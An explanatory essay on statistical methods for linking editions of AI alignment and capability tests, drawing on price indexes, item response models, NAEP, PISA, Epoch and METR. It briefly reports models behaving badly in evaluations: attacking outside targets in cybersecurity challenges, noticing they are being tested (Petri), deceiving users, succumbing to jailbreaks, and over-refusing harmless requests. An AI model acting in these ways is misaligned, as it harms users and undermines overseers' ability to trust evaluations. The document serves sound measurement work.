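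The chained Laspeyres index has a different fault. It applies the same 1992 weights to each week's percentage changes, so it can rise even when prices return to where they started. If one of two equally weighted goods halves in price and then doubles again while the other's price stays the same, the index falls from 1 to 0.75 and then rises by half, to 1.125. A developer who averages percentage changes across categories at each release and chains the results would make the same mistake. Updating the weights doesn't fix it. When Feenstra and Shapiro used the previous week's spending as weights, the index for one store typically rose by more than 20% a week, which compounds to a factor of over 10,000 in a year.

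Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, studied a wider range of goods, using 65 weeks of data on 19 categories from over 100 stores in an Australian city. Their results became less believable as they used more links. For toilet paper, the chained Fisher index rose by 0.4% with quarterly links, but fell by 1.4% with monthly links and by 20.1% with weekly links. A chained weekly Laspeyres index for the same product rose by 11,855%. In a revised version of the paper, Diewert, Fox and Ivancic (2009) found that the choice of time period changed chained Fisher estimates by 0.28% to 29.73%, depending on the category.

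The Fisher index drifted down in Australia, while the Törnqvist index for American tuna drifted up. Both drifts result from the timing of purchases. Ivancic and colleagues point out that households that stocked up during a sale buy less than usual just after it, so the price increase when the sale ends gets too little weight. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* gives the same explanation. Downward drift seems to be more common, since *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data* (2017) notes that chained indexes frequently drift below fixed-base ones.

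Alignment tests should drift much less than this, because a series of model releases has perhaps ten links instead of 64, and no category's share jumps a hundredfold for a week. But test builders change the mix of items because of the failure rates they are trying to track, whereas shoppers at least respond to prices for their own reasons.

### Comparing every pair of periods

The fixed-base index avoids drift but ages badly, because fewer and fewer of the original products are still on sale. Ivancic and colleagues recommend a compromise called GEKS, after the statisticians Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, which economists developed for comparing prices between countries. It compares every pair of periods directly and then averages over all the routes between them. If $F_{jk}$ is Fisher's index from period $j$ to period $k$, and there are $M$ periods, then

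$$\text{GEKS}_{jk} = \prod_{l=1}^{M} \left(F_{jl} \times F_{lk}\right)^{1/M}$$

Each term goes from $j$ to $k$ by way of some period $l$, and GEKS is the geometric mean of these detours. The result is the same whether the analyst goes from one period to another directly or through any others, so it can't drift. For the example with categories X and Y, starting from a failure rate of 10%:

| Period | Chained Fisher | GEKS |
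|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 10.0% |

GEKS brings period 4 back to 10%, but it shows a rise from period 2 to period 3, when neither category rate changed. The pairwise comparisons are inconsistent with one another, and GEKS spreads the inconsistency over all the periods instead of letting it accumulate at the end.

The other drawback is that each new period changes the whole history, because it adds a new route between every pair of old periods. In the example, the figure for period 2 would be 15.0% when first published, 15.5% after period 3 and 15.3% after period 4. Statistical agencies traditionally never revise a consumer price index, so Ivancic and colleagues propose a rolling version. It calculates GEKS over the latest 13 months and uses only the newest monthly change to extend the published series.

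On the Australian data, the monthly chained Fisher index ended below GEKS in at least 15 of the 19 categories, by as much as 5.1% after 15 months. The rolling version of GEKS ended within 0.2% of full GEKS in every category. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because with a 13-month window only two of the 15 months had to be linked on. Over many years, the rolling version also becomes a chained index and could drift.

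An AI developer can tolerate revisions more easily than a statistical agency can, because pensions aren't tied to past failure rates. The developer only has to give each revised series a version number. But if every release has results in the same categories, applying a standard mix of categories is simpler than GEKS, and it never drifts or needs revising. GEKS is more useful when categories come and go, because it can compare each pair of releases on the categories they share.

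### OpenAI's two sets of disallowed requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) looks like an ideal place to try a join. It has results for the same models on both the saturated standard set of disallowed requests and its harder replacement, Production Benchmarks, just before OpenAI planned to stop publishing the old set. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, also covers both sets, and has four models in the overlap. With equal weight for each category, the failure rates are:

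| Model | Standard set | Production Benchmarks | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.58% | 11.8% | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95% | 18.8% | 20 |
| o4-mini | 1.29% | 17.4% | 14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.01% | 15.2% | 8 |

Joining by ratios would require the ratio between failure rates on the two sets to be the same for every model, but it varies from 8 to 21. Changing the scale doesn't help. Suppose OpenAI had run gpt-oss-20b only on the standard set and used GPT-4o as the link. The predicted failure rate for gpt-oss-20b on Production Benchmarks would be 19.9% by points, 33.2% by log-odds and 39.9% by ratios. The actual rate is 15.2%. All three methods predict that gpt-oss-20b would do worse than GPT-4o, but it did better. Any sensible scale keeps models in the same order, so none can join two editions when that order reverses between them.

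Part of the trouble is that a saturated set produces very few failures. On nonviolent illicit requests in the standard set, o4-mini failed 0.9% of the time and GPT-4o 1.7%. Those rates would fit one and two failures out of about 116 prompts, in which case a single response doubles the ratio between the models. On violent illicit requests, all four models scored a perfect 1.000, which leaves no ratio to calculate, yet their failure rates on Production Benchmarks ranged from 15.5% to 36.7%.

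The two sets also test different things. Unlike the standard set, Production Benchmarks consists largely of long conversations that resemble real use. GPT-4o did not fail any of the standard set's self-harm prompts, but it had the highest failure rate of the four models in both of the new set's self-harm categories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which introduced Production Benchmarks, shows a similar contrast. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as at parity with o3 on the standard set, but on the new set ChatGPT agent's average failure rate was 10.0%, compared with 17.7% for o3. It therefore makes sense to end the old series and begin a new one.

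Later cards offer a better chance, because each reports Production Benchmarks for at least one model from the card before. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Thinking for its own card, and OpenAI tested it again for the GPT-5.4 card:

| Failure rate | Harassment, GPT-5.1 card | Harassment, GPT-5.4 card | Nonviolent illicit, GPT-5.1 card | Nonviolent illicit, GPT-5.4 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 18.5% | | 13.5% | |
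| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.3% | 29.4% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | 19.0% | | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 21.0% | | 0.0% |

On harassment, GPT-5.4's reported figure (21.0%) is worse than GPT-5's (18.5%), but the two figures come from different cards. Joining the cards through GPT-5.1 puts GPT-5.4 at 16.9% by points, 17.8% by log-odds and 18.1% by ratios on the earlier card's scale, all slightly better than GPT-5. This correction depends entirely on the 4.1-point difference between GPT-5.1's two results. If that difference is only chance, the join has added an error instead of removing one. The safest reading is that there is no clear change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

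For nonviolent illicit requests, joining by points gives GPT-5.4 a failure rate of −2.3%, so the impossible result in the invented example also occurs with real figures. Joining by ratios or log-odds gives 0%, which is possible. But if GPT-5.4 were the only link to the next edition, the chain would end there because there would be no nonzero rate to multiply.

Using two link models shows how fragile a join is. OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5's fast model for an addendum to the GPT-5 card, then retested both alongside GPT-5.1 Instant. For nonviolent illicit requests, GPT-5.1 Instant's estimated failure rate on the addendum's edition of the test is 15.2–15.4% with the October version as the link and 12.7–13.7% with the August version. The choice of link model matters more here than the choice of scale. With several link models, a developer can average the results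 and report how far apart they are.

Results for a link model can shift within days. The gpt-oss card reports a 20.5% failure rate for o4-mini on threatening hate in Production Benchmarks, and the GPT-5 card, published two days later, reports 27.6%. A developer who takes a link model's score from an earlier document instead of rerunning the model would carry any such shift into every later figure.

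### Petri 2.0

Petri is Anthropic's open-source tool for automated alignment tests. A researcher writes short instructions, called seeds, that each describe a scenario. An auditor model acts out each scenario with the model under test, and judge models score the transcripts from 0 to 1 for traits such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so comparisons over time depend on how the seeds have changed.

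For the first release of Petri, in October 2025, Anthropic ran 14 models on 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised those seeds in January and added 70 more, for a total of 181. At least two models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have results from both releases.

Besides adding new seeds, Anthropic rewrote old ones to make the scenarios more realistic, and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Petri 2.0 also used new judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), none of which had been released by October. An overlap model can correct for all these changes at once, provided they affect every model alike.

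Anthropic's experiment suggests that changes to the test don't affect all models equally. It ran ten models with and without the two realism changes, leaving out the 70 new seeds. For Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often a model remarked that it was being tested. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took less unprompted initiative, apparently because the opportunities for misbehavior now came later and were easier to miss. Linking the editions through Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore misstate the change for a Claude model.

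The 70 new seeds also affect the average by changing how often each trait has a chance to appear. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on the "largely arbitrary" share of seeds that could elicit a behavior. If none of the new seeds gave a model reason to deceive a user, every model's deception score would fall to 111/181, or 61%, of its former value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would drop from about 0.07 to 0.04 with no change in the model. Joining the editions by ratios would correct for this exactly, unlike joining them by points.

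Anthropic could isolate the effect of the new seeds without any further runs. It ran every model in the Petri 2.0 comparison on all 181 seeds, so it can average each model's scores over the 111 older seeds and again over the full library. Each of those models then links the two seed sets. To measure the effect of the rewriting, the classifier and the new judges, it would still need to run a few models, including at least one Claude model, on the October version as well.

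## Linking tests through estimates of item difficulty

A developer that has withdrawn its older models cannot run them on a new edition, so it cannot link the editions through shared models. School testers always face this problem, because the pupils who were nine in 1984 are older by the time of the next test. Testers also have to retire items that teachers and pupils have come to know. They link editions by carrying some items over from one to the next. Results on the shared items show how the two groups of pupils compare, and testers use that comparison to work out whether the new items are harder than the old ones.

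The simplest version uses a formula with one number for each test-taker and one for each item. If $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $i$, then

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's trait, here its tendency to respond safely, and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. This is the one-parameter item response model, or Rasch model. A model whose trait is one unit higher has about 2.7 times the odds of a safe response, and it has that advantage on every item. Adding the same number to all the traits and all the difficulties changes nothing, so the analyst has to fix one value by choice, for example by setting Model 1's trait to zero.

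### Three models and three shared items

Suppose that a developer ran Models 1 and 2 on edition 1 and Model 3 only on edition 2. Each edition has five items, and the developer ran every model many times on each. The figures are failure rates:

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (edition 1 only) | 10% | 5.3% | |
| b (edition 1 only) | 5% | 2.6% | |
| c (shared) | 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
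| d (shared) | 40% | 25% | 14.3% |
| e (shared) | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |
| f (edition 2 only) | | | 50% |
| g (edition 2 only) | | | 40% |
| Crude rate | 25.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |

Model 3 has the worst crude rate of the three models. To link the editions, the developer first sets Model 1's trait to zero. Model 1 fails item e half the time, so its log-odds of failure are zero and e has difficulty 0. The same calculation gives −0.41 for d and −1.39 for c. Model 2's odds of failure are half of Model 1's on every item, so its trait is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

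Model 3 fails on 20% of its runs on item e, so its odds of a safe response are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 1.39. Since e has difficulty 0, Model 3's trait is also 1.39. Items c and d lead to the same value. We can now use Model 3's trait to find the difficulty of the new items. Model 3 fails half the time on f, so f's difficulty equals Model 3's trait, 1.39. The same method gives g a difficulty of 0.98.

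With all the traits and difficulties on one scale, the developer can estimate the results missing from the table. Model 1 would fail about 80% of its runs on f and 73% on g. On edition 2 as a whole, the failure rates would be 52.5% for Model 1, 38.6% for Model 2 and 26.0% for Model 3, so the models improved steadily and the test became much harder.

The comparison of Model 3 with the others still depends entirely on c, d and e. The new items add nothing to it, because their difficulties are estimated from Model 3's own results. They become useful when another model takes edition 2.

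Real data never fit this neatly, and AI developers also have only a handful of models from which to estimate each item's difficulty, whereas estimates for school tests come from thousands of pupils. Running one model 200 times on an item shows how hard the item is for that model, but the item may be easier or harder for the next one.

### Checking that shared items have kept their difficulty

The link assumes that a shared item is as hard in the new edition as it was in the old one. If item d had leaked into Model 3's training data, Model 3 might fail on it 2% of the time instead of 14.3%. A developer can look for this by calculating how far the log-odds moved from Model 2 to Model 3 on each shared item:

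| Item | Model 2 fails | Model 3 fails | Shift in log-odds of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 11.1% | 5.9% | 0.69 |
| d | 25% | 2% | 2.79 |
| e | 33.3% | 20% | 0.69 |

Under the Rasch model, all three shifts should be equal, apart from chance variation. Item d has moved 2.10 further than the average of the other two. With 200 runs per model and item, that gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Keeping d in the link would double Model 3's measured lead over Model 2, from 0.69 to 1.39. Comparing each item with the average of the others is better than comparing it with the average of all the items, because a bad item pulls the overall average toward itself.

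The check only compares items with one another, so it can fail when several become easier together. If c and d had both leaked, e would appear to be the item that had changed, and a developer who dropped it would be left with the two leaked items. If all three had become easier by the same amount, the check would flag none of them, and the whole change would count as an improvement in the model.

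### The 1986 reading anomaly

Something like this happened to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests large national samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1986 reading results were hard to believe. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial apparent fall among 9- and 17-year-olds since the previous test two years earlier, alongside a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Archie Lapointe, who directed NAEP, told Education Week (1988) that none of the experts it had consulted had "come up with a flaw", but also that "there's something wrong here".

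NAEP held back the comparison with earlier years and used its 1988 assessment for an experiment. It gave one group of pupils the 1984 booklets and another group the 1986 booklets. Both groups were drawn from the same population in the same year, so a difference in their results had to come from the booklets.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the outcome in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The large falls probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick and colleagues did not think the results were fully understood, and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 figures out of its trend reports. They advised,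 "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and recommended that NAEP use new items for long-range trends only after the items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

Comparing items with one another gives little protection against context effects, because a new context can shift every shared item at once. The context of an alignment item includes the system prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and it can have a large effect. When the UK AI Security Institute reworded its cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra's log-odds of attacking outside targets fell by about 3.5, two and a half times the distance between Models 1 and 3.

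AI developers can repeat the 1988 experiment more easily than NAEP could. NAEP needed two groups because pupils would remember questions they had already answered. A developer can run one model on the shared items in both formats, in separate sessions, and check whether the results agree.

### How PISA estimates linking error

Even sound items never shift by exactly the same amount, so the link depends partly on which items the testers happened to carry over. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, publishes an estimate of this linking error. Up to its 2012 round it worked from the spread of the shifts:

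$$\text{linking error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the item shifts}}{\sqrt{\text{number of shared items}}}$$

PISA also adjusted for the fact that several items may belong to one reading passage and shift together.

Suppose four shared alignment items shift by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 between two models. The average shift is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the linking error is 0.13. For a model with a 20% failure rate, one linking error in either direction gives a range of about 18% to 22%. Running the models more often on the same four items makes each shift more precise but doesn't remove real differences between the items. To halve the linking error, the developer needs 16 shared items instead of four. Each link in a chain of editions adds a new linking error.

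Since 2015, PISA has used a more direct method. It rescores the earlier round with the new item difficulties and measures how far the countries' averages move. A developer can do the same with old models if it kept their results for each item.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known uses of these methods in AI measure capability, not alignment. They are still instructive, because their test items keep changing.

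The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. The index treats a whole benchmark much as a school test treats a single item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

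where $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty. This is the Rasch formula with an added slope, $\alpha_b$, for how sharply the benchmark separates models. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and index values for 264 models, and a model needs at least four scores to qualify. Many models have scores on several benchmarks, which links the benchmarks to one another.

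Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and issued a corrected version. The index includes both versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. Epoch AI rescales scores on the old version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, which turns a raw score of 40% into about 70%. If a model has taken both versions, the index uses only its score on the corrected one. No model therefore links the two versions directly, and their relative difficulty depends on how the models that took each version did on other benchmarks.

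Epoch AI estimates all its values jointly, so new data can change a model's value even if nobody has tested that model again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight. The values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never change, because Epoch AI defines the scale by setting them to 130 and 150. If new benchmarks made GPT-5 look weaker, it would stay at 150 and the models around it would rise. An alignment index built this way would need a new version number with each update, as a GEKS series does.

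### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent evaluator, takes its difficulties from outside the AI results altogether. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, most of them in software, and uses the time they need as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve for each model, to predict success from human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If $h_m$ is the horizon and $t_i$ the human time for task $i$, the curve is

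$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \beta_m\,(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t_i)$$

In METR's method, the logarithm of a model's time horizon corresponds to the trait, and the logarithm of the time people take on a task corresponds to the task's difficulty. In principle, METR needs no shared items, because it can put any new task on the scale by timing people on it.

In January 2026 METR (2026) put this to the test by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then estimated 14 models again. Half of the published changes are large:

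| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also moved to different testing software, so it ran three models on the new suite under both systems. Each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes between the two. METR therefore attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

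METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. It adds that this is not very reassuring, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily. METR explains the changes by saying that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But the time a task takes people was supposed to account for its difficulty. If tasks that take people an hour were always equally hard for an AI, a different selection of tasks would change the estimates only by chance.

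Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used an item response model to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises with human time, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 4-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions of GPT-4 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a 57% drop in the horizon may reflect only a small change in how often the model succeeded.

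METR's longer trend, which starts in 2019, still shows a doubling time of 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old values. If these models' time horizons had also fallen on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, the long trend would be steeper too.

A model's time horizon is generally less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon equally, so it doesn't affect the growth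 rate. Errors that affect only the long tasks would distort the growth rate more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The strongest models have since outgrown the enlarged suite, on which METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable. METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on work that called for judgment, a difference that a single number for capability hides. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

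### Does a single trait order the models?

Alignment tests have a more serious version of the same problem. The Rasch model requires that a model with a higher trait do better on every item, apart from chance. Yet a test of refusals normally contains harmful requests, where answering is the failure, and harmless ones, where refusing is the failure. Suppose that a developer trains a new model to be more cautious:

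| | Fails on harmful requests | Fails on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 5% |
| New model | 5% | 10% |
| Shift in log-odds of a correct response | +0.75 | −0.75 |

If the items shared between two editions are all harmful requests, the link places the new model 0.75 above the old one, and if they are all harmless requests, 0.75 below. With half of each, the two models come out equal, so the measured trait mostly reflects which items the editions share.

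The check for drifting items makes this worse. If eight of ten shared items are harmful requests, the two harmless ones stand out because their estimated difficulty moved in the opposite direction. A developer who followed the usual procedure would drop them as faulty, which would remove the only evidence that the new model refuses harmless requests.

Opposite movements also occur outside refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance, and gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's two sets of disallowed requests.

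There is good evidence that one trait is not enough to describe even capability. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions. They extended the Rasch model by placing every language model and item on a map, where a model is expected to do better on items closer to it. In a separate analysis of 100 of the language models, the map improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials, even after allowing for the type of task and the correct answer.

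On one group of yes-or-no questions, BgGPT got all 122 right where the answer was "yes" and none of the 128 where it was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, yet their scores were almost the same, at 49% and 51%. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would also get similar scores on a refusal test with equal numbers of requests that should and shouldn't be refused.

Luo and colleagues also estimated how much such leanings toward particular answers contributed to each model's score. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. When the scores excluded the answer leanings, Phi-3 ranked 814th and DeepSeek-R1 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the right one. When Luo and colleagues made a similar adjustment on another set of questions, the ranking agreed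 less well with the one from a different scoring method. The analyst has to decide what the score should measure before any statistical model can help.

For alignment, linking several narrower scales, each through its own shared items, is more practical than fitting a map like Luo and colleagues', which takes far more models than any one company has released. Harmful and harmless requests each need at least one scale. A developer can test whether a scale is narrow enough by dividing its items into two kinds, estimating every model's trait from each kind, and checking whether the models rank in the same order.

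Agents add a difficulty that no number of shared items can remove. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far agent leaderboards can be trusted to rank models. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models:

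$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{IM}$ and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ measure how much particular tasks and particular scaffolds favor particular models, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining noise. The test has $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the task and noise terms but not the scaffold term.

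Across nine capability benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) was between 0.935 and 0.994, while for rankings of the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

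Hardy and colleagues did not study alignment, but in alignment tests the system prompt clearly corresponds to their scaffold term. Changing the system prompt reversed the order of Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests. A developer who links two editions of a test under a single system prompt learns only how the models compare under that prompt, and has to run the shared items under several prompts to compare the models in general.

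## Test items chosen because an earlier model failed on them

Comparing two models on the same items is fair only if the developer did not choose those items because one of the models failed on them. Many safety tests use items chosen this way. Recent models handle most prompts well, so a random sample yields few failures, and developers instead test on failures they already know about and want to fix.

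OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are a well-documented example. This harder set replaced the company's saturated test of disallowed requests. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI explains that it built the set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI repeats this in the Astra card.

OpenAI also uses past failures in other tests:

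- Factual errors: conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake.
- Jailbreaks: prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set "expected".
- Bias: more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased responses.

### Failures that do not repeat

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. The old model has a 1% chance of failing on each of 9,000 of them and a 30% chance on each of the other 1,000. One run yields about 90 failures from the large group and 300 from the small one. The developer keeps these 390 prompts, 3.9% of the total, as a test.

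The old model failed on all 390 prompts because they were chosen that way. If the developer runs the same model again, it will fail on about 1% of the 90 and 30% of the 300, which makes 91 failures, or 23%. Each prompt entered the test partly because the model tends to fail on it and partly by chance, and the chance part does not carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the developer had retrained the model between the two runs and the retraining had done nothing, the fall from 100% to 23% would still have looked like a success.

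Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) provides data for estimating the size of this effect. They collected five responses from each of two small open models to 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 responses per prompt in a separate run. Qwen 2.5 7B had almost the same overall failure rate both times (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

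In the five-response run, those 771 prompts produced about 2,135 failures, or 2.8 per prompt. On average, each failure therefore had at least 1.8 others among the remaining four responses to the same prompt. If a developer built a test from the failures in a single run, Qwen would fail again on at least 44% of it. The same calculation for Gemma 3n E4B gives at least 28%. Both figures are above the 23% in the example but far below 100%.

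When the earlier model is retested on the items it failed, its failure rate probably falls more in some categories than in others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters a response). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts across the 20 runs. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. A developer who didn't retest the earlier model could mistake the instability of copyright requests for progress on copyright.

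A fresh run of the old model on the selected prompts removes the bias, and in the example it takes only 390 responses, but it does not remove recurring grading errors. When one of the Broadwaters scored 200 responses by hand, they agreed with only 81% of the automated grader's failure labels. A test built from failures will include prompts whose responses were wrongly labeled as failures, and if the grader misjudges a prompt every time, it will do so again on the fresh run.

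### A successor that fails on different prompts

Suppose the developer trains a successor that also fails on 3.9% of the 10,000 prompts, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's. The 390 prompts that the old model failed on are no harder for the successor than any others, so it fails on about 15 of them, or 3.9%. The old model fails on 23% of them in a fresh run. The successor looks six times better, although the two are equally safe. Even a successor with an overall failure rate of 10% would look more than twice as good as the old model.

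If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two models' chances of failing on a prompt, and $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ their averages over all prompts, then

$$\text{B's failure rate on A's failures} = \bar p_B + \frac{\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\bar p_A}$$

The covariance measures how much the same prompts are hard for both models. When it is zero, B fails on the test at its ordinary rate. When B is the old model itself, the covariance is the variance of $p_A$, and the formula gives 3.9% + 19.4% = 23.3%. Real successors fall in between. If half of the 1,000 prompts that were hard for the old model are also hard for the successor, and 500 other prompts replace the rest, the successor fails on 12.5% of the test and looks nearly twice as good as the old model.

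For the same reason, no single conversion factor can turn every model's results on a hard set into rates for ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the bias prompts are an order of magnitude harder than standard traffic, and OpenAI divides each model's result by 10. That is right only if every model fails ten times as often on the chosen prompts as on ordinary ones. In the example, the correct divisor is six for the old model and one for the successor. Dividing both results by six would put the successor's ordinary failure rate at 0.65% instead of 3.9%.

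In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias directly, though on tests of language understanding. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, discarding the items that were easy for that model. Stronger filtering models generally left sets that were harder for every model. But almost every model ranked lower, often by several places, on a set filtered with its own underlying model, and none ranked higher.

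In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took multiple-choice items from an exam for Ukrainian judges, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options without the question, and removed the items it could usually guess. Haiku guessed right on 20.4% of the 8,128 remaining items, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the items, scored 51.5% on them. On a sample of the removed items, the two models scored almost the same, 80.0% and 78.9%.

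GPT-5.6 is the stronger model, so selection does not explain the whole gap on the remaining items. But Ovcharov also found that models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but the better guide is the 0.58 found after excluding one model that answered "A" to almost everything.

### How much this affects OpenAI's results

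Comparing improvement on the selected items with improvement on other items gives a rough idea of the bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged. The reduction was about the same on fact-heavy conversations that OpenAI describes as representative. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by roughly 30% on both sets. A strong bias against GPT-5.5 Instant would have produced a larger improvement on the flagged conversations than on the representative ones. However, the flags came from users of "prior models". If most of those models were older than GPT-5.5 Instant, there was less reason to expect a bias against it.

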